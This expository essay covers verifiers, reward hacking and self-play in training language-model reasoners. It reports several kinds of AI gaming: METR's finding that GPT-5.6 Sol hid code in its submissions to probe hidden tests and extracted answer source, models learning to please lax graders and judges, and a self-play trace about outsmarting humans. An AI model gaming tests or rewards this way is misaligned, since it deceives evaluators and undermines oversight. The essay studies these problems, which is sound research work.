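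OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The engineers named tests that let incomplete work pass as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

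The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A score of 80.3% would then mean the model passed at least a third of the broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were lax, or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports a similar weakness in R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks built for training, even though developers may take more care over tests used for training than over benchmarks. A program that searched for wrong solutions able to pass the tests found one for at least 25% of R2E-Gym tasks and for 28.5% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified.

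### Cheating and the length of tasks

A model can also look for such weaknesses itself. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, observed this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of software task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It counts a success as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

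| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three use the same model and the same attempts. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

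METR did not investigate how the model came to cheat, and notes that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model does so. It found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches this behaviour would probably catch worse behaviour too. If later models appear to cheat less, METR would want to know whether they had stopped or had only learned to avoid detection.

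### Errors that a model can learn to cause

A check can be wrong often and still be useful in training. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the check accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻, a wrong one earns ρ⁺, and the difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Reinforcement learning of the kind used for R1 compares each answer with others to the same question, so it learns from J, the share of right answers the check accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect check has J = 1. A check that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has J = 0.8, which should slow learning by about a fifth. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was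 about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50.

The formula assumes that errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which gives a J of only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards.

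Errors that depend on how an answer looks are more dangerous, because a model can learn to produce that look. In another experiment, researchers altered a checker for arithmetic tasks so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". After training, the model answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% when trained with the unaltered checker. When the checker instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When such a trigger worked only half of the time, the model did not learn to use it.

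Similar failures happen without anyone deliberately causing them. One model trained with a language model as judge ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its answers, because the judge tended to approve anything that began that way. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, most of them into empty answers. The survey also describes judges that approved a response of a single colon.

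Reward hacking often starts small and can't be detected from the score alone. If a check accepts a share p of a model's answers, and a share q of those accepted answers are hacks, then the share of all answers that are correct is p(1 − q). If training raises p from 40% to 80% while q goes from 30% to 70%, the reported success rate doubles, but real success falls from 28% to 24%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracked these quantities in experiments that started with different shares of hacks among the accepted answers. When hacks started at 10%, real correctness rose throughout the recorded training. At 30% it rose and later fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning, while the check accepted more and more answers in the last two cases.

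*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training the same starting model with an exact check and with a weaker one. The model had to explain decisions by naming the features that determined them. Training with the exact check for 150 steps raised its true score from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. The weaker check tested only whether the named features were enough to produce the decision. With it, the reported score reached 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to name too many features, for instance eight where three determined the decision, because extra features did not make an explanation fail the weaker check.

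### Reward hacking under a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how reward hacking grows during training in medicine and science. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against either the weak grader or the strong one. At regular intervals, they counted the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit but all three panel models rejected.

With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were unearned rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The scores it gave kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the unearned share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, most often giving full credit to a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

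The strong grader applied the rubric well, but the rubric was incomplete. When the panel models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions. When the same models judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% penalised faults. This may be because it is easier to list the useful contents of an answer than the ways it can mislead.

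Both findings rely on models judging other models, with one training run per setting, and the panel might share the graders' blind spots. *Rubric Dropout* found the same divergence with a different pair of graders. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the better grader's score fell 22 points from its peak while the weaker grader's score kept rising. The weaker grader can't simply have been too generous by a constant amount, because the two scores would then have risen and fallen together.

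Distillation can pass reward hacking from one model to another. In one experiment from the survey, six models learned from the reasoning traces of other models, and 1.2% of those traces contained hacking. Two of the six began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. A developer who trains each model on the previous model's answers therefore needs to filter those answers by something better than the reward used to train the previous model.

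Periodic trusted checks help only if they are frequent. In the experiments with planted flaws, using a correct checker at every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using one at every second step. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of checkers for robots, states more generally that a check used as a training reward must have no errors that a search can reach, and that agreement with people on ordinary examples doesn't establish this.

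A Go program that finds a strange way to end up with more points has found a good way to play, because all anyone wants from it is to win. The nearest thing to an exception is an early attacker that beat KataGo by exploiting a gap between the computer's scoring rules and human convention. Scoring in Go is also as accurate for a superhuman player as for a beginner. Checks on language hold up less well as models get stronger. One checker that had no known answer to compare against caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

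### Christiano's loop without an outside score

If every outside score is a flawed substitute for a winner, one alternative is to use no outside score. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed this in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), published the day after DeepMind announced the program. He was concerned with *alignment*, which is whether an AI system tries to do what people want. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about.

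In Christiano's scheme, a weak policy A takes the place of AlphaGo Zero's network. Calling A many times, which is called amplification, produces a better decision than calling it once, as tree search does in Go. Training then teaches A to reach that decision in one call, and the cycle repeats until further amplification no longer changes the answer, which is also the fixed point in Go. If A answers questions, amplification could mean splitting a question into parts and giving each to a copy of A, or having A think for longer.

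The safety argument works by induction. Suppose the starting policy is aligned, that combining many copies of an aligned policy gives an aligned system, and that training a new policy to copy an aligned system gives an aligned policy. Then every policy in the sequence is aligned, however capable it becomes, without anyone having to write down a reward. The argument is valid, so the dispute is over its premises. Christiano himself ruled out tree search as an amplification method because a search that pursues a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he thought that letting a well-meaning policy think longer might.

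Christiano described AlphaGo Zero's amplification as MCTS plus "a rollout to see who wins", a rollout being a game played quickly to its end. A reader later objected that AlphaGo Zero, unlike AlphaGo Fan, doesn't use rollouts. If Christiano meant the self-play games, which are played to the end, those come after the search and supply training data. The mistake doesn't undermine his proposal, but it obscures where the outside score enters. In AlphaGo Zero, the score enters mostly through training, which compares the network's estimates with the results of finished games, and Christiano's loop has no such comparison.

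### The 2018 experiments

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea a year later under the name *iterated amplification*. An expert H splits a question into a few simpler ones, gets answers to them from the current model X, and combines these into an answer to the original question. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so H does only a small part of the work. This second model and copies of X then answer many more questions together, and X trains on the results.

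At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to answer those, and with its help H can then answer slightly harder ones. If H consults two copies of X each time, X imitates one person after the first round, a group of three after the second, and seven after the third. After n rounds it imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 after ten rounds.

The experiments used five puzzles with exact solutions. In one, the model is given a shuffle of 64 items and must compute where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions. To find the position after six repetitions, H asks where the item is after three, then where an item starting there would be after three more. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and following a chain of variable assignments.

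X learned all five puzzles, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle. Errors build up because an answer that combines two sub-answers is right only when both are right. If X is right 95% of the time on the easier questions, two independent sub-answers are both right about 90% of the time. The errors stayed small enough for X to keep improving.

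The test was easier than the problem that motivated it, as the paper acknowledges. H was a program that split every question correctly, so the experiments did not test whether people can divide up real problems. H could also ask basic questions, such as where one shuffle sends an item, and always received a correct answer. The loop had no outside reward, but these reliable facts and an exact method for combining them determined the right answer to every question. The results show that the loop can be stable under those conditions. But no method of combining estimates of a transit plan's cost, usefulness and risk is known to be correct.

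Christiano and colleagues also expected to learn a reward from the amplified system's judgements in many real applications, and to train X to maximise it. That would bring back a grader that X could learn to fool, although the grader would become more capable as X did.

### Objections to iterated amplification

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that tree search works as amplification because at some point "someone actually wins the game", which keeps the policy grounded in reality. He later withdrew part of his comment because he had misunderstood how Christiano meant to amplify. Christiano still agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the experiments. Another participant suggested that iterated amplification is also grounded, since the chain of consultation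 ends with a person who has no copies to ask. The reply was that a simulated game has a real winner even when both players move at random, while a discussion between copies of a model has no comparable outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made a related point with a Go program of his own invention that chooses slightly better moves the longer it runs. One could train a copy to jump straight to the state it reaches after 100 steps, run the copy for longer, and repeat. If the program has a limit that no amount of running overcomes, the loop will stop improving there, because it has no outside measure of whether its play is still getting better. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than a person thinking for as long as they like, but he did not consider this a strong objection, since he expects people who think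 for long enough to reach good enough answers to the questions that matter.

Yudkowsky mainly objected to the premise that aligned parts make an aligned whole. Thousands of honest clerks could each carry out one small step of a calculation that none of them understands. Together they could design a weapon without any of them intending it, and their good intentions would not affect the result. He thought a large system of limited agents could solve hard problems only by running reasoning that no single agent follows. He also expected that a much smarter system trained to win such agents' approval would learn to manipulate them, much as the small Qwen model learned to please a weak grader.

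Christiano replied that systems go wrong because of particular optimisation pressures, and that he hoped to build weak agents free of those pressures and combine them without adding new ones. He wasn't assuming that good parts always make a good whole, and he agreed that the approach would have failed if the agents ended up carrying out a harmful optimisation together. He thought the disagreement was about whether hard thinking can be divided into pieces that each agent understands, and he proposed settling it with experiments. The 2018 puzzles can't settle it, because the researchers already knew how to divide them.

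A commenter named Ofer doubted the other premise, that training can copy an aligned system without spoiling it. Ordinary training can give a model unintended aims, and preventing this restricts which models developers can train and how. Ofer expected developers who ignored those restrictions to build much stronger systems, which would win out unless governments intervened. He gave a 10% chance that a safe system of this kind would take at most five times as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. These guesses apply to a narrow version of the proposal, in which all copying is by supervised learning. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he gave perhaps as high as a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually produce harmless agents as capable as the best of their kind.

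### Models that grade themselves

Recent experiments use a cruder loop without an outside score or a human expert. The model attempts a question many times, and training rewards the attempts that reach the most common answer.

Rewarding attempts that match the most common answer can produce mostly correct rewards even when that answer is wrong. Suppose that, of a model's 16 attempts, three give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer and twelve each give a different wrong answer. The rewards are wrong for the first three attempts and for the one right attempt, but correct for the other twelve, or 75% of the total. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were.

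Majority-vote training on small sets of questions, or on the test questions themselves, can raise scores considerably. It lifted a Qwen mathematics model with 7 billion parameters from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. However, there is evidence that this model saw the AIME and MATH-500 problems before the experiments began. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them from memory, while a Llama model completed 3.8%. Even random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewards for correct answers. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, but a rising score on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a reward carried information.

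The gains stop when training runs longer on large sets of questions. In a study that compared several rewards of this kind, all of them made the model collapse by about 1,000 steps, even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In another study, the model's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward increased. A model can always raise its reward by agreeing with itself more often, and it agrees with itself completely when it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong.

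Average scores can hide the damage done by training with self-made rewards. Across three models, this training led to a loss of the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and a gain of only 0.7% new ones. Yet the models' success rate in single attempts stayed level or rose, probably because they had become more consistent on the problems they could still solve. Several stabilisation methods delay the collapse, but none can correct an answer the model consistently gets wrong.

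A little outside checking makes a large difference. In one experiment, supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random. In another, the model's majority answer counted only if the proof checker Lean accepted a proof of it. All three models trained this way did about as well as they did when rewarded using the true answers. One averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks, against 35.56% with the true answers. This remedy is limited to subjects where an exact checker exists.

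## Self-play and the supply of training problems

A language model that trains on its own reasoning needs a supply of problems as well as a way to check its answers. AlphaGo Zero never ran out of problems because it played against itself. Its games kept reaching positions that nobody had chosen in advance, and its opponent improved whenever it did, so the games stayed at the right level of difficulty.

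Most reasoning models train without an opponent, on a fixed set of problems that people wrote or collected. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity*, describe the shortage of such material as a bottleneck. A fixed set also becomes less useful as training continues, because the model masters some problems and never solves others. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, repeatedly trained a 7-billion-parameter prover on 3,323 problems in the proof language Lean. In their best run of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never solved 1,346 of them.

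### Why a problem needs the right difficulty

Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong method for a problem, and picks the right one 20% of the time. A success earns 1, which is 0.8 above the average reward, and raises the right method's score by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A failure earns 0, which is 0.2 below the average. It lowers the wrong method's score and raises the right method's score by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The right method's score therefore rises by an average of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 per attempt. For any success rate p, the average increase is p(1 − p).

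| Success rate p | Average push p(1 − p) | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 85% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.25 | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 19% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

A model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, and the training signal is strongest when it solves the problem half the time. Methods such as GRPO, which compare several attempts at the same question, learn nothing when every attempt gets the same result. In Go, two equal players each win about half their games, so self-play keeps the signal near its strongest without anyone having to adjust the difficulty.

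A language model that writes its own problems needs an explicit target for their difficulty, because it will write trivial problems if it is rewarded more when the solver succeeds and impossible ones if it is rewarded more when the solver fails.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks the results. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest. Take a program that squares a number:

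- In *deduction*, the solver gets the program and the input 3 and must predict the output, 9.
- In *abduction*, it gets the program and the output 9 and must find an input that produces it. Python accepts both 3 and −3.
- In *induction*, it gets a short description and some input-output pairs, such as 1 → 1 and 2 → 4, and must write the program. Python then tests that program on pairs the solver has not seen.

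Zhao and colleagues supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, each prompt included a few of the proposer's earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The system ran every proposed program twice in Python and rejected any that crashed, used certain system packages, or gave different outputs on the two runs.

The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it is 0 if the solver never solves the task. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver still solves at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts per task, the expected reward is highest for tasks that the solver has about a 26% chance of solving on each attempt.

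The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the general base model and one specialised in code. The table gives average scores on three coding tests and six mathematics tests. The other trained models were trained by reinforcement learning on problems that people had collected.

| Model | Collected problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
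| General base model, untrained | none | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | not comparable | 56.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the general model | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Absolute Zero, from the general model | none | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Code model, untrained | none | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| AceCoder, from the code model | 22,000 in coding | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |
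| Absolute Zero, from the code model | none | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |

The code model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points although it had practised only on its own programs. Its overall score was 1.8 points above that of Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best model trained on collected problems, but Open-Reasoner-Zero had started from the general version. When Absolute Zero also started from the general version, Open-Reasoner-Zero was ahead by 1.8 points. Absolute Zero's general model also did no better overall than Alibaba's instruction-tuned version, so part of its gain may have come from learning to answer in the way the tests require.

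Among the code models, the gains grew with size, from 5.7 points overall at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on collected mathematics problems.

Further experiments on the general model tested which parts of the method mattered. Training on deduction alone gave 43.3% overall, compared with 46.8% for all three task types. Hiding the earlier tasks from the proposer gave 43.8%. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for tasks, the score was 45.4%, so rewarding the proposer accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) goes further and samples suitable tasks without training a proposer.

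### What self-play did to the models

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) first tested whether Absolute Zero's code models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, could solve anything their base models could not. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem and the base models with many. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern for RLVR, but here the base models' lead was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of the self-made tasks may have helped preserve the range of problems the models could solve.

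They also prove that this kind of training can't produce an answer to which the base model assigns zero probability. Language models give almost every text some probability, so a second version of the proof covers very unlikely answers and limits how much their total probability can grow in one training step. But growth of 1% per step would multiply a probability by about 21,000 over 1,000 steps, so the proof doesn't rule out new abilities after long training.

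Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction tasks that the proposer had written at different stages of training and had the base and trained models answer each one eight times. The later tasks were harder, so the proposer did raise the difficulty during training, as an improving opponent does in Go. The trained model wrote longer answers to these later tasks, while the base model adjusted its answers much less.

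Variety, measured by *entropy*, declined during training at both model sizes, however. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain of one. It fell less in a 3-billion-parameter model whose proposer received no training, and it was always higher when a model was proposing tasks than when it was solving them.

Another experiment replaced the proposer's reward with one that peaks at a success rate p of exactly 50%. The change barely affected entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%. The quantity p(1 − p) measures how strongly a task changes the model, but a task at the peak can still teach little that is useful for other tasks.

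### SPIRAL: games as practice for mathematics

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model plays both sides of three games that, like Go, are zero-sum: noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a simplified poker with three cards), and a negotiation game. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then its move. When the game ends, training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely.

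The two sides often have unequal chances. The first player has an advantage in noughts and crosses, for example, so a win from that side is weaker evidence that the model played well. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the results for each side of each game and train on how far each result departs from that average. Without this adjustment, the models' reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

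After 400 training steps, the average score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on eight tests, six of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. For comparison, the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate 25,000 games played by a much stronger Qwen model, and its average score was 39.7%.

They also trained the model against opponents that did not improve, instead of a copy of itself. Against an opponent that made random moves, the model collapsed. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, it improved at first and then levelled off.

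| Training step | Wins against Gemini, when training against it | Wins against its own version from 16 steps earlier, in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

At the start, the fixed opponent was too strong for the model to learn from the results. Later the games were close enough to give a strong signal, since p(1 − p), where p is the model's win rate, is 0.23 at both 37.5% and 62.5%. Progress still slowed, and Liu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the model learning to exploit one opponent's habits. A steady 50% win rate in self-play doesn't by itself prove progress, because a model that never changed would also win half its games against itself. The evidence of progress comes from games against other opponents, such as the larger Gemini 2.0 Flash, against which the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate at Kuhn Poker rose from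 21.5% to 53.9%.

The model in SPIRAL plays only against its current self, without the league of past opponents and specialised attackers that DeepMind built for AlphaStar. Its games are also tiny. A hand of Kuhn Poker can end in only 30 ways, counting every possible deal, but training on that game alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 43.4%, almost as high as training on all three games. This gain can't come from an endless supply of new positions, which mattered so much in Go.

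It seems more likely that the games drew out habits of reasoning that the model had already picked up from human text. Liu and colleagues used another language model to look for such habits in the transcripts. Late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. Models that started with more training gained little from SPIRAL. An instruction-tuned Llama model improved by 2.0 points, and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 1.4.

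The survey by Yu and colleagues describes a case where reinforcement learning on a single example worked about as well as training on 7,500. If a short training run mostly draws out skills the model already has, a shortage of problems won't hold it back. The shortage matters more in a long training run meant to teach the model to solve problems it can't yet solve.

### Aiming at unsolved problems

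Bailey and colleagues ran Lean experiments of this longer kind. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of one 7-billion-parameter prover, called the *Solver*, the *Conjecturer* and the *Guide*. For every problem that the Solver has not yet solved, the Conjecturer writes a simpler, related one. The Solver tries each problem eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The Guide scores each new problem for relevance and clarity, and is not trained further during self-play.

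The Conjecturer gets no reward for a problem that the Solver never solves or that is among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, its reward is the Solver's failure rate on the problem multiplied by the Guide's score. The Solver trains only on correct proofs of problems it solves at most half the time.

This method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning had not solved. Bailey and colleagues also fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of all 3,323 problems it would eventually solve, and the estimate was 7% higher for this method than for ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had solved more of the problems than a related prover with 671 billion parameters. But the large model made only four attempts at each problem, about 13,000 in total, and was not trained on the problems. The comparison shows what long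 practice on a fixed set of problems can achieve, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time:

- Without the Guide, the Conjecturer drifted into long statements made of many alternatives joined by "or". Their share rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original problems. These statements gave the Solver more to train on but helped it less.
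- A Conjecturer that did not see the unsolved problems, and had no Guide, wrote plenty of difficult problems. The Solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.
- A Conjecturer that received no training, like the fixed Gemini model that wrote AlphaProof's practice variants, beat ordinary reinforcement learning. But the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote.

The Guide had a modest effect on the final result. The estimated share of problems solved was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and this 1.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which the estimates varied when the researchers refitted the curves. Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved problems appears to have mattered more.

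A loss of variety in the Solver also disrupted the method. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with CISPO, its answers to each problem began to vary little between attempts, and its success rates clustered at 0 and 1. The Conjecturer gets no reward at either extreme, so it stopped learning, and the final result was no better than CISPO without self-play.

Other systems have had similar trouble. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that proposer-and-solver methods improve quickly and then collapse as their proposers drift toward trivial or unsolvable tasks. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied one of these methods, R-Zero, which writes mathematics questions and takes the solver's most common answer as correct. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch. That penalty fell during training,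 which suggested growing variety, but the questions increasingly repeated those of earlier rounds and required the same reasoning. For instance, a question about chickens and rabbits may need the same steps as one about cars and wheels.

*R-Diverse* translates each question into a short program and compares it with the programs for all earlier questions. The 4-billion-parameter base model scored 42.6% on seven mathematics tests. R-Zero raised the score to 49.1% in three rounds, after which the score typically stalled or declined. *R-Diverse* reached 50.7% in three rounds and 52.6% in five.

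In theory, such a loop could run for a long time. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems grows exponentially even when the proposer moves through the network at random. They also propose a measure of diversity to counter the drift toward needlessly complex theorems. Their result depends on assumptions about the prover and the network that may not hold in real mathematics.

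### Where the human choices went

Zhao and colleagues present Absolute Zero as learning without any human-curated data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that self-play "relocates curation to the anchor", the part of the system that turns the model's output into usable feedback. People still decide what counts as a valid task and a correct answer, even though they no longer choose the problems.

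| System | Practice material | What decides success | What people still chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Programs with inputs and outputs | Python interpreter | Three task types and the rules for a valid program |
| SPIRAL | Three games | Rules of each game | The games |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Lean statements | Lean | The target problems and the Guide's criteria |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | The solver's most common answer | The rules for difficulty and repetition |

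The objection is right about where the human choices went, but moving them still saves a lot of work. One interpreter can check any number of programs, while AceCoder's training needed 22,000 collected problems. AlphaGo Zero also depended on rules that people had written, and its self-play was still useful.

Self-play saves less human work when people have to judge which tasks are worth doing. Nobody has to do that for Go, where winning is the whole aim. Running a program in Python can confirm what it does, but not whether the puzzle built on it is good practice for anything. Bailey and colleagues made that judgement themselves by reading problems from a long test run, noting the flaws and telling the Guide to give lower scores to problems that had them.

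Having fewer people choose the tasks also means fewer chances to notice when training goes wrong. In one trace, a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that such systems still need oversight.

Programming, formal mathematics, games and some kinds of planning have an exact way to check answers. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem in words, along with a mathematical version and code that passes it to optimisation software. The solver sees only the words and must reconstruct the mathematical version and the code. The software can solve the mathematical version exactly, but it can't confirm that the words describe the same problem.

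A program can partly verify tasks on websites and computer systems by checking whether the right file exists or the right setting has changed. Verification is weaker for questions about documents. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes SPICE, a system that draws both its questions and its reference answers from documents, so any mistake in a reference answer becomes part of the training.

Answers about medical advice and safety can't be checked automatically, so a person or another model has to judge them. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) extends self-play to such areas by training a judge alongside the proposer and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers that the researchers rank in advance, placing the solver's answer above the proposer's and an answer built from separately solved parts above one written in a single attempt. Chu and colleagues credit the judge's training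 with most of the sustained improvement. But the rankings assume that one method works better than the other, and no outside check corrects them when, for example, the single attempt produced the better answer.

Bailey and colleagues explain why it is hard to extend self-play beyond Lean. In Lean, a proposer only has to write a statement, because Lean can check any proof of it. For a programming exercise, the proposer would also have to write the tests. For a robot, it would have to supply a goal, a simulated world and a way to score success. Bailey and colleagues are still hopeful, because people learn from problems they set themselves even though they can check their answers only imperfectly.

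## What the Go results say about the speed of AI progress

People began arguing about what AlphaGo Zero meant for AI as a whole as soon as DeepMind announced it. The argument continued a debate that Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began in 2008 about a scenario they called *foom*. In this scenario, one AI system improves itself within weeks or even hours until it is far more capable than anything else in the world. Yudkowsky thought this would probably happen at some point. Hanson expected the gains to spread across many firms and systems, with no single one far ahead.

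### Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero

Hanson had argued that a system's power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, which takes a long time to collect. Go players had spent centuries accumulating such knowledge, including standard corner sequences, tactics and methods for training children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than they did. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took this as evidence that human knowledge is a weak barrier to rapid gains in AI.

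Yudkowsky also thought the result was evidence against Hanson's view of the industry. As he understood that view, many companies supply one another with specialised components, which keeps any one laboratory from pulling far ahead. One laboratory built AlphaGo Zero, and the program was simpler than its predecessors. In about two years, Go programs had gone from having no real chance against professionals to playing far above their level, and none had redesigned itself along the way. Yudkowsky concluded that AI can make sudden gains even without self-improvement.

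The comparison between three days and several centuries is weaker than it looks because AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in those three days. A professional who played 1,000 games a year would need 4,900 years to play as many. AlphaGo Zero was fast because many chips worked in parallel, not because it learned more from each game than a person does.

Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He expected Hanson's defenders to fall back on the claim that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast learner would take a long time to discover. He wanted them to state this assumption openly and watch for evidence against it. Measuring learning in games instead of days makes the assumption more plausible. Extra chips can generate simulated experience faster, but they can't make a clinical trial or a harvest finish sooner.

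### Hanson's reply and a later scoring

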